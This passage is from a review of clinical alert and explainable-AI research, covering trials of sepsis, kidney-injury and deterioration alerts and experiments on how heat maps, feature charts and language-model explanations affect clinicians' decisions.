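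Across the whole trial, 0.9% of the intervention group and 0.7% of the control group developed a clot, a difference that could be due to chance. Low acceptance of the advice is unlikely to be the main reason the intervention group did no better, although Walker and colleagues mainly blame it. Only nine of the 77 clots in the intervention group occurred after a team declined treatment. Even if every team had agreed and the drug had prevented all nine, the group would still have had 68 clots, compared with 58 in the control group. Most of the others occurred in high-risk children for whom the haematologists made no recommendation, either because treatment was unsuitable or because nobody reviewed their records (reviews took place only on weekdays).

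*AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (Walsh, Long and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol for testing a similar model in adults. The alert goes directly into the electronic record and fires only if the patient isn't already receiving preventive treatment and has no known reason to avoid it.

### When acting on a correct alert doesn't help

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a correct alert does any good. The trial included 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island whose kidney function had suddenly declined. The alert used a fixed rule rather than AI, and fired when the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, had risen by a set amount. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, a pop-up appeared when a doctor or other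 prescriber opened the record. For the other half, the software logged the alert without showing it to anyone.

The pop-up slightly changed what clinicians did. They ordered continuous intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with a visible alert and 34.8% of those without one, and recorded the kidney injury in 70% of cases with an alert and 63% without. But patients with alerts did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the other group.

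At the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group. Wilson and colleagues looked for an explanation in fluids and other drugs, the number of kidney consultations and the number of other alerts, but found none. They suggest that the alert might have distracted clinicians from more important problems or pushed them to do something unnecessary, perhaps for fear of being sued.

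The researchers describe this finding as a hypothesis for further study. They had planned to compare the hospitals, but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group. But the death rate at the non-teaching hospitals had also been 8.6% in the two years before the trial, so the usual-care group's death rate wasn't unusually low.

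Nearly all of these alerts were correct, because the creatinine level that triggered them also defines acute kidney injury. They failed to help patients partly because the condition has no proven general treatment. Dismissing one would usually not have harmed the patient. A correct sepsis alert is more likely to be useful, because sepsis can be treated with antibiotics.

Some randomised trials of other alerts have had better results. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when doctors had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. NEJM Journal Watch reports a trial of a machine-learning system that analysed nurses' notes and observations as they entered them, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000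 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Its alerts probably reflect some of what nurses already suspect, but they could still help a doctor who hasn't noticed the problem.

These trials measured the effect of having an alert at all, so we can't tell from them whether patients whose doctors dismissed the alert would have done better if someone had acted on it.

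### Sending a team automatically

A hospital can also make sure someone responds to an alert whatever the ward doctor thinks of it. RWJBarnabas Health, which runs 11 hospitals in New Jersey, uses software that notifies a rapid response team when a patient's score on the Epic Deterioration Index reaches a high threshold. These teams are specially trained staff who go to the bedside of a patient in trouble. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients found that mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Calls to the rapid response team also became more common, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026).

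If the automatic calls caused the improvement, ward staff had been failing to call for help for some patients who needed it. One possible reason, based on the data/frame theory, is that they were preserving an earlier explanation of the patient's condition. A doctor who attributed a fast pulse to pain that morning may take it less seriously than a newly arrived team with no earlier explanation to preserve.

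But the hospitals changed several things at once. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the researchers credit staff education and greater awareness as well as the alerts and automatic notifications. Mortality may also have been falling for other reasons. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review of 18 studies, found 19% lower mortality with sepsis alert systems. Its result is uncertain for the same reason, because hospitals often introduce an alert alongside other improvements in sepsis care.

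*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) handled this problem better. It studied 9,938 patients at one academic hospital that used the same index with a shared procedure for nurses and doctors. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. If a hospital sends alerts at a score of 60, for example, patients who score 59 and 61 are almost equally ill, but only the second group gets the alert. The intervention led to a 10.4 percentage point drop in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

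That study counted fewer rapid response calls as a success, whereas in New Jersey more calls were part of the plan. A nurse and doctor who examine a patient together after an alert may prevent a crisis, or they may do the rapid response team's job themselves, so that no call is needed. Deaths would be a clearer measure. The result also applies mainly to patients near the threshold and can't show what would happen to those with much higher scores.

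### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies randomly assigned what happened after a doctor dismissed an alert. A trial could have the ward doctor respond first, then have the software randomly assign each dismissed alert to either no follow-up or an examination of the patient within an hour by a nurse or doctor from another team. The two groups would then differ only by chance and by the second examination. If the patients who were examined again received treatment sooner and died less often, some of the dismissals had been harmful. If they only had more blood tests and antibiotics, the ward doctors had been right to dismiss the alerts.

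Such a trial would need to be very large. Suppose that 5% of patients with dismissed alerts die, that 13% have sepsis, and that a second examination lowers mortality among those with sepsis by 3.3 percentage points, the difference in the TREWS study. Overall mortality would fall only from 5% to about 4.6%. A trial would need roughly 39,000 dismissed alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and the two groups together would be more than four times the number that the five TREWS hospitals recorded in two years. A trial that measured the time to antibiotics could be much smaller, but it would also have to count unnecessary prescriptions, which the TREWS researchers had no good way to measure.

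Doctors might also behave differently once they knew about the second examination. Some would dismiss alerts more freely because a colleague might catch their mistakes, and others would act on doubtful alerts to avoid being checked. To detect this, researchers could introduce second examinations in only some units and compare how often doctors dismissed alerts in units with and without them.

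## Whether explanations change what clinicians do

Showing clinicians the reasons for each alert might stop them from dismissing some alerts they should act on. Many clinicians say that explanations would help, but people can like an explanation without making better decisions because of it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude to the AI, from reliance, which is how much its output changes a person's decision. Reliance is appropriate when people use the AI's output where it is better than their own judgement and ignore it where it is worse. An explanation could increase trust or agreement with the AI without making reliance more appropriate.

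### Heat maps and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested explanations on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician received nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause. Two cases had no AI output. Six came with an AI prediction, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

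Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The two intervals for the standard model overlap heavily, so the heat map's extra 1.5 points may be due to chance. With the biased model, the heat map's effect could have been anywhere from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2 points.

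The biased models had flaws that a heat map could expose. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that had learned to estimate age but that the researchers presented as a pneumonia detector. It gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat map highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the errors to be obvious and was surprised that clinicians didn't notice them. Without heat maps, clinicians lost accuracy mostly by diagnosing conditions their patients didn't have.

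To catch the error, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, notice that they were in the wrong place and conclude that the prediction was worthless. The published results don't show which step failed. Some clinicians may have made up a reason why the bones were highlighted, as Kaur and colleagues imagined a radiologist doing, and others may have barely looked at the heat map. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and answered an online survey. Even so, the result casts serious doubt on the US Food and Drug Administration's hope that clinicians will catch a model's mistakes by reviewing its logic.

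### Sepsis advice and four ways of responding

In the next experiment, explanations improved clinicians' opinion of the AI but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied AI advice on treating sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The tool was a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known research model. It assigns a patient's condition to one of 750 states, then recommends whichever of 25 dose combinations it estimates will give patients in that state the best chance of survival.

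Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients from a hospital database. They had no AI advice for the first patient and only the AI's written recommendation for the second. For the third, a chart also showed the five features that had most influenced the choice of state. For the fourth, a different chart ranked five treatments and showed how often earlier clinicians had chosen each. The researchers had picked moments when the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

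Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it included the feature chart than when it gave only the written recommendation, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with all three versions, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice. Each percentage comes from 24 decisions, so the margin of error is about 20 points either way, and the study could have missed a fairly large effect. The fixed order also makes it hard to separate the effect of the charts from growing familiarity with the tool.

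The recordings were more informative than the averages. Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns:

| Response | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment every time, sometimes without mentioning the AI |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted parts of the advice, such as the fluid but not the vasopressor, or postponed part of it |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice when unsure and overrode it when sure |
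| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

Counting how often clinicians agree with the AI misses much of how they respond to it. One clinician who negotiated with the AI had no real objection to the vasopressor it recommended, but wanted to try fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids failed. Another, in the group that ignored the AI, said its advice had made them think more about vasopressors than they normally would, but still gave fluids.

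The charts persuaded some clinicians and put off others. One abandoned a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing how few earlier clinicians had done so. Another rejected a recommendation because the feature chart listed low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, and the clinician couldn't see why that would favour fluids over vasopressors. The chart showed only why the software had put the patient in a particular state, so it couldn't explain why patients in that state should get fluids.

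Clinicians also rated cases as harder with the ranked treatments than with no AI. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that explanations gave them more to consider, especially when the reasons did not match their mental model of the patient. The extra thought could be a benefit if it leads to a better decision, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because nobody knows which treatment was best for these patients. Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a check of how the circulation responded to raising the patient's legs. One said they would do both if the AI disagreed with them about fluids. On a ward, that would count as acting on the AI's output, but the experiment only recorded treatment choices.

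### What physicians looked at and what they found useful

An explanation can help a physician reject bad advice only if the physician pays attention to it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive-care physicians looked in a simulated hospital room. Each physician examined a mannequin, read the chart and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for the next hour. A screen then showed four kinds of explanation alongside a dose recommendation, which the researchers had made up to be either safe or clearly unsafe. The physicians could then change their prescription.

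The physicians looked at the AI screen much more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians evidently noticed that something was wrong, but the results don't clearly show that they turned to the explanations to find out what.

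This is only weak evidence that explanations are useless. The sample was too small to detect a modest increase in attention. More importantly, the researchers showed identical explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so reading them more carefully could not have helped physicians tell safe advice from unsafe. The physicians seem to have relied on their own knowledge of dosing. Their final noradrenaline doses differed from the unsafe advice by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe advice by 0.04.

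Afterwards, the physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each kind were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. A hospital that chose an explanation by asking staff which they liked might therefore pick one they rarely use.

Nicolson and colleagues found that, in a different task, clinicians' ratings of explanations were a better guide to whether the explanations helped them. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first without AI, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with the model's training images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second improvement was not statistically significant. Some participants did worse when they saw explanations. The participants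 who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved.

The explanations slightly raised participants' confidence in their own estimates, but their trust in the model did not rise and may have fallen. Agreement with the model rose from 70% to 73% and appropriate reliance from 66% to 69%, but both changes could be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants lost trust because the explanations did not match how they judged fetal age by eye. Participants' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Sonographers don't normally estimate fetal age by eye, so these results may not apply to a doctor judging a familiar disease.

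### Three formats for a language model's advice

The best result for explanations comes from a randomised experiment with language models, which can generate explanations in ordinary sentences. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

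The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others received advice from a February 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats. Twenty-four saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Thirty saw a differential diagnosis that listed five possible diagnoses from most to least likely, with a brief reason for each. Twenty-three saw a chain-of-thought explanation, which goes step by step from the findings to one diagnosis. The researchers left the model's mistakes in all three formats.

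In the table, "followed" means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, or the first diagnosis on the model's list if it gave a list. Where there is a range, the figure depended on whether the model's reasons were correct.

| | Single diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on list), 80% (anywhere on list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
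| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the chain-of-thought group did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the five-diagnosis group by 9.7 points.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a list of five possible diagnoses, which seems to have made wrong advice especially persuasive. The researchers suggest that such a list looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. But radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. They did better than that group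 because the model gave them correct advice more often and they were more likely to accept it.

The prompt that produced the chain of thought also made the model right in one more case out of 20. If radiologists would otherwise have missed that case, it could account for four or five of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model's answer and reasons were correct, radiologists were still more accurate with the chain of thought. When they kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the chain of thought no longer had a significant effect. Radiologists got 94% of those diagnoses right with it, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis. The researchers point out that the second test discards the cases in which the AI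 made the most difference.

The accuracy of the reasons had little effect. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the chain of thought was also right and 94% of the time if it contained errors. They don't seem to have checked each step. An experienced radiologist may have recognised the correct diagnosis and skimmed the rest, which would do no harm in these cases. But the result suggests that clear writing or apparent thoroughness may have mattered as much as the reasoning.

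### Tests with risk predictions

None of these experiments used a risk alert. The nearest comparison is with general practitioners (GPs) deciding whether to refer patients who may have cancer. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes two studies of British GPs who saw a risk estimate from QCancer, an algorithm that predicts cancer. In the first, the estimate changed GPs' inclination to refer in 26% of cases but reversed their decision in only 3%. The changed decisions were more consistent with clinical guidelines. The follow-up, by Pálfi and colleagues (2023), added a chart showing how much each factor contributed to the prediction, but this did not improve GPs' trust in the algorithm or their use of it.

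Studies of sepsis predictions have mostly tested whether clinicians understand the reasons given for them. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) tested this with 15 nurses and a second group of 15 doctors and other providers. Each participant completed eight assessments and said whether they found the SHAP values useful. Clinicians need to understand a chart to use it well, but a nurse could read every bar correctly and still dismiss a true alert. The kidney transplant test by Roller and colleagues measured physicians' predictions, but it showed the risk score and the reasons together, so it can't separate their effects.

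Small samples make it hard to interpret studies that find no effect. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of clinical tools that explain their output and found that they typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, for example, used eight clinicians and 40 patient records to compare no AI, a recommended dose, and a recommended dose with reasons. It found only a slight improvement in accuracy, which could have been due to chance.

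A trial on a hospital ward would have to be far larger. If clinicians act on 60% of correct alerts and showing the reasons raises this to 70%, researchers would need about 350 correct alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If only a quarter of alerts are correct, they would need about 1,400 alerts in each group, and more if the same few clinicians answer most of them. Judging by the number of TREWS alerts, a large hospital could collect that many.

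### Why an explanation may not improve decisions

An explanation can help a clinician tell a true alert from a false one only if it looks different in the two cases and the clinician recognises the difference. Many explanations don't help in this way because they describe the model's calculation rather than the patient's condition. For example, a fast pulse would appear at the top of a chart of the model's most influential inputs whether sepsis or pain caused it.

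Clinicians may like a feature chart because it matches what they already expect. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician praised a chart for putting NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top. "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance," the clinician said. This is reassuring about the model in general, but a doctor who already knows the marker is raised learns nothing new about the patient. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) have since tried a different approach with 25 physicians, using reasoning cues meant to support particular parts of a treatment decision.

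Some explanations are also unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect what produced the output. Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many heat-map methods produce images that do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain. The feature chart in the sepsis treatment study came from a second model, which the researchers trained to predict the state the first would assign. They chose their method partly because its explanations looked more "clinically sensible" than the alternatives. That is a reasonable way to make a chart readable, but the chart could then show familiar factors when the model relied on strange ones. Similarly, a language model's fluent chain of thought may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

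But a faithful explanation isn't enough either. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the heat maps correctly showed that the biased model was using the wrong parts of the X-ray, yet clinicians' accuracy still fell by about nine points.

A third difficulty is that a persuasive explanation can also make wrong output more convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which was not specifically about clinicians, found that people who saw only an AI's predictions followed accurate ones more often than inaccurate ones. Explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more, but reliance on inaccurate predictions rose at least as much as reliance on accurate ones. Fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were designed to persuade. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*,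 members of the public in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment found explanations more convincing when they were vague.

Clinicians have more knowledge to help them resist. In the same dermatology experiment, DHInsights reports, written explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the prediction alone, but their confidence better matched whether they were right. Still, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In a thesis on whether to admit patients with COVID-19, Orlowska found that clinicians complied with explained predictions 86% of the time, although only half of the predictions were correct. That result alone can't show that the explanations caused the compliance. *Beyond Explainable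 AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that helping people verify an AI's output is more reliable than explaining it.

Persuasion matters more for risk alerts than for diagnostic advice, because most alerts are false. Suppose a ward receives 100 sepsis alerts, of which 25 are correct. If showing the reasons makes clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to act on any alert, they would be expected to act on 5 more correct alerts and 15 more false ones.

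| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts acted on | 15 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| False alerts acted on | 15 of 75 | 30 of 75 |
| All alerts acted on | 30 | 50 |
| Share of those that were correct | 50% | 40% |

Clinicians are no better at telling which alerts are true, even though the rise in the hospital's acceptance rate from 30% to 50% would look like a success. They attend to five more patients with sepsis and 15 more without it. That may be worthwhile if acting means examining the patient, but it is less so if acting means giving antibiotics.

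## What an alert must say to be reconsidered

A doctor who believes a patient is recovering normally can explain away most single facts. A fast pulse may be pain, and a high risk score may be a mistake. To change that belief, an alert probably has to include something the doctor doesn't know yet and can't easily explain away. Designers have tried several kinds of content that might do this, from recent changes in the patient's readings to other doctors' treatment choices. Few have measured whether the content changed what clinicians did, and much of the evidence is about what clinicians liked.

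### Changes since the last visit

Most explanations of an alert describe the patient at one moment. A list of risk factors might put a fever at the top even though the doctor saw it this morning and has already dealt with it. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) instead tried to explain why a patient's predicted risk had risen since the doctor's last visit.

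One study used intensive-care records to simulate a doctor who had assessed each patient 12 hours after admission. Every two hours for the next 12 hours, a model recalculated the patient's risk of dying in hospital. An alert fired when the risk had grown by at least half and reached 20%. The test included only patients with at least 40 new measurements, too many for a busy doctor to check one by one.

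The most successful method compares the patient with an imaginary version whose results have stayed the same since the last visit. For each measurement, it calculates roughly:

Contribution = (new value − old value) × average sensitivity of the risk between the two values

Suppose a patient's temperature has risen from 36.7 °C to 38.9 °C. At 38.9 °C, a small further rise may barely affect the predicted risk, because the patient already has a high fever. Averaging the effect of a small rise over the whole range also captures any jump in risk around 38.0 °C, where a fever begins.

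An intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly judged the three results that each method picked for 40 alerts. They thought 57% of the best method's choices showed that the patient had got worse, compared with 24% of results picked at random. Simpler statistical methods scored 52%, and the best method's lead over them could be due to chance.

One patient with presumed sepsis shows why changes in a patient's readings matter. The predicted risk of death had risen from 62% to 86%. A simpler method picked out a high temperature, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, but all three were present before the rise. The best method picked out a fall in mean blood pressure from 95 to 74. A reading of 74 isn't alarming by itself, but a physician who reviewed the case thought such a fall needed urgent investigation. A doctor's explanation from the morning round might well account for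 the fever, but it could not account for a fall in blood pressure that happened afterwards.

Even a list of recent changes doesn't show causes. The model linked a lung volume of 500 ml, which is normal, with high risk because doctors more often set ventilators to a fixed volume for sicker patients. Similarly, doctors give noradrenaline to patients in shock, so a list could make the drug look dangerous when it is lowering the risk. For this reason, Hardt and colleagues limited their explanations to laboratory results and vital signs. The clinicians interviewed by Blythe and colleagues wanted models to help them understand why a patient was deteriorating, but the researchers point out that most risk models can't do this.

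Clinicians often ask to see trends. "The trend is the biggest thing," a registrar told Blythe and colleagues. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, discussed five displays with 21 nurses and physicians who care for critically ill children. The displays explained a model's estimate of a child's risk of dying in hospital. Participants said that a child whose risk had been high for days might worry them less than one whose risk was lower but had just risen. They also wanted to see the usual risk next to each prediction, since 40% is more alarming if the usual figure is 2%. They wanted to know what treatment the child was receiving, because a low consciousness score is expected in a sedated child. These were opinions from focus groups, and nobody used the displays to make a decision.

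### Eight cues for doctors treating sepsis

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* takes the closest look at how particular pieces of information affect doctors' reasoning. The researchers joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds at four hospitals and interviewed clinicians about their most difficult patients. They then asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they planned treatment for four patients with sepsis, using real records. All 25 were fellows, who have finished residency and are just beginning to make their own treatment decisions. Each planned treatment for one patient without AI and for the other three with a different AI display each time.

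The researchers built seven displays from eight kinds of information, which they call reasoning cues. The displays drew on a model that searched past records for the 100 patients most similar to the current one.

| Cue | What the display showed | Main effects on physicians' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent features | What the patient had in common with similar patients | None observed |
| Unusual features | How the patient differed from similar patients | Helped resolve contradictions |
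| Risk score | How many similar patients died, or later received a vasopressor | High or low scores confirmed a plan; middling scores prompted physicians to gather information |
| Difference in risk between plans | Whether similar patients did better with a particular treatment | Helped physicians choose between plans, and sometimes led to doubts or a new explanation |
| How common a plan was | How many similar patients received it | Common plans gave reassurance; rare ones raised doubts |
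| Consensus | Whether over 60% of similar patients had the same treatment | Confirmed or settled a plan; a lack of consensus suggested that several plans were reasonable |
| Mention of a plan | The name of a treatment | Raised an alternative |
| Recommended plan | A treatment presented as best | Physicians accepted it, adapted it or found reasons to reject it |

The one cue with no visible effect was also the one that most resembled an ordinary feature list. But it was involved in at most a dozen decisions, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

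Naming a treatment seems to have made physicians more likely to consider it. "Richard", a man in his 70s, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Every AI display for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered diuretics, compared with one of the six who worked on his case without AI. If the mention made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Nine of the twelve gave the drugs. The recorded decision of Richard's real clinicians didn't include diuretics, so the mention seems to have changed decisions without necessarily improving them.

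Unusual features led physicians to look for more evidence. One patient, "Deborah", had low blood pressure, and the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason to limit fluids. Her latest heart scan, however, showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag searched for more evidence about her heart and concluded that the disease had resolved and she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who treated her without AI gave more than a litre. The flag pointed towards less fluid, so the physicians weren't simply obeying it.

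When physicians agreed with the AI, it was mostly because it confirmed what they already thought. One physician, for example, became more confident about trying fluids first after the AI predicted a low chance that the patient would need vasopressors. Confirmation is of little use to a patient whose doctor is wrong, because it reinforces the mistake. Physicians rarely accepted information that conflicted with their first assessment, and did so only after a surprise had led them to form a new one.

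Physicians sometimes turned against their own plans because other doctors had chosen differently. The researchers saw this four times. One physician selected diuretics on the screen, remarked that "pretty much nobody did that", and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. But earlier doctors may have made the same mistake as the current one. If most doctors on a surgical ward attribute a fast pulse to pain, showing what they did would encourage the next doctor to dismiss the alert.

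The clearest case of re-framing began with a confusing prediction that a patient would do best with neither fluids nor vasopressors. Surprised, the physician looked for a reason and thought of propofol, a sedative that can lower blood pressure. If the drug was responsible, the patient's sepsis might be less severe than it looked. The physician moved closer to the AI's advice, still giving some fluid but planning to stop if she improved. Another physician was surprised by similar advice for "Heather", who had liver failure, and also thought harder about the case, but disagreed with the AI. That physician concluded that her liver disease was damaging her kidneys, which made vasopressors seem even more necessary.

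These results may not carry over to risk alerts, because everyone in the study already knew the patients had sepsis. Clinicians on the six teams said protocols largely determine their first steps when they suspect sepsis, and the researchers doubt that cues would change those decisions. Physicians were also open to help mainly when they thought a case was complicated, but several saw nothing complicated in patients whom the researchers had chosen for their complexity. A ward doctor who thinks a patient is recovering normally from an operation may ignore all eight cues.

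Timing also mattered to the clinicians. One clinician on the team wanted AI that would "short-circuit" faulty habits of thought, but physicians in the second part of the study wanted to examine the case themselves before seeing unusual features. Another said that Heather's heart rate would deserve more thought only if the first treatment failed. The study did not measure whether any cue improved decisions.

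### Suggesting a test

A doctor can order a test without giving up the current explanation. One who is fairly sure that a fast pulse comes from pain can still measure lactate, and the result may prompt a reconsideration that the alert didn't. None of the eight cues recommended a test, but middling risk scores had a similar effect. After reading that Heather was as likely as not to need vasopressors, one physician decided to give a small, rapid dose of fluid and watch her response. A clinician on one of the teams explained that "response to treatment is diagnostic information."

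A junior doctor told Blythe and colleagues much the same about sepsis. This doctor might hesitate to take blood cultures from a patient with a low-grade fever and a slightly fast pulse, but a tool that showed a reasonable chance of sepsis would help justify them. The doctor already suspected sepsis a little and wanted support for checking. An alert that contradicts the doctor's view may be less persuasive.

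A prompt to order a test can also become a nuisance, as the repeated lactate prompts did at the hospital that later adopted TREWS. The prompt would at least have to disappear once someone had done the test or given a reason not to.

### Named diseases and passages from the notes

A clinician who receives a general deterioration score has to work out which diseases might explain it. A nurse manager told Blythe and colleagues about responding to a high score by going through common complications, starting with the worst. If the patient had a fast pulse, for example, the manager would think of a blood clot in the lung. A less experienced nurse might not know where to start.

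An alert that named a disease would help such a nurse, but it could also fix attention on the wrong one, as the nurse educator in the same study had seen happen with sepsis. Blythe and colleagues therefore recommend that, when the diagnosis is uncertain, a model should not suggest diseases until someone has assessed the patient. This advice is sensible for a clinician who is going to the bedside anyway, but less useful for a doctor who sees no reason to go.

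One compromise is to name several possibilities and give the evidence for and against each. Tim Miller, an AI researcher, calls this "evaluative AI" and bases it partly on the data/frame theory. In his example, a skin cancer tool rules out unlikely conditions, lists a few plausible ones, and leaves the doctor to decide. Comparing conditions takes more effort than reading a single answer, and a list can also mislead doctors. The radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues often followed the first of five diagnoses when it was wrong.

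An alert that names a disease can give it some support by quoting passages from the patient's notes. In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to search intensive-care records for signs of cancer, pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. Their software scores each passage separately, so a clinician can see how much it raises or lowers the predicted risk of each disease. Four clinicians reviewed a patient's record for about three minutes, estimated how likely each disease was, and then saw the model's predictions and at least two passages.

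The clinicians changed an estimate in seven of 58 reviews. After reading a passage that described an irregular heart rhythm and a risk of fluid in the lungs, one clinician raised the estimated likelihood of that condition from unlikely to somewhat likely, and later notes showed that the patient developed it. In one other review, a clinician raised the estimate for a disease that the later record confirmed. The remaining five changes, mostly increases, involved diseases that the later record did not confirm. Persuasive passages in sepsis alerts could have the same effect. The changes cannot be attributed entirely to the passages, because the clinicians had already seen the model's predictions. The four clinicians were also members of the research team.

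Of 42 passages of evidence that the language model had written in its own words, five contained invented or partly invented information. One described a bleeding bowel lesion that, according to the report, the patient no longer had.

Explaining an alert by highlighting words from the patient's notes avoids invented text. *Explaining alerts from a pediatric risk prediction model using clinical text* (2025) describes a tool that does this for deterioration alerts. Its developers built it from 39,406 admissions to a children's hospital in Wisconsin. It highlights phrases from notes written in the 12 hours before an alert, such as "rapid breathing", "grunting" and "distension". A doctor who had last seen the child in the morning would find "grunting" hard to ignore, since it is a sign of serious breathing difficulty in a small child.

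The highlighted phrases come from a second model that learned to predict when the first would send an alert. They show what staff tend to write about children who set off alerts, which may differ from what set off a particular alert. One of the phrases was "fall risk", from which a doctor would learn little about why a child was deteriorating. The developers reported no test with clinicians.

### Confidence flags and a place to look

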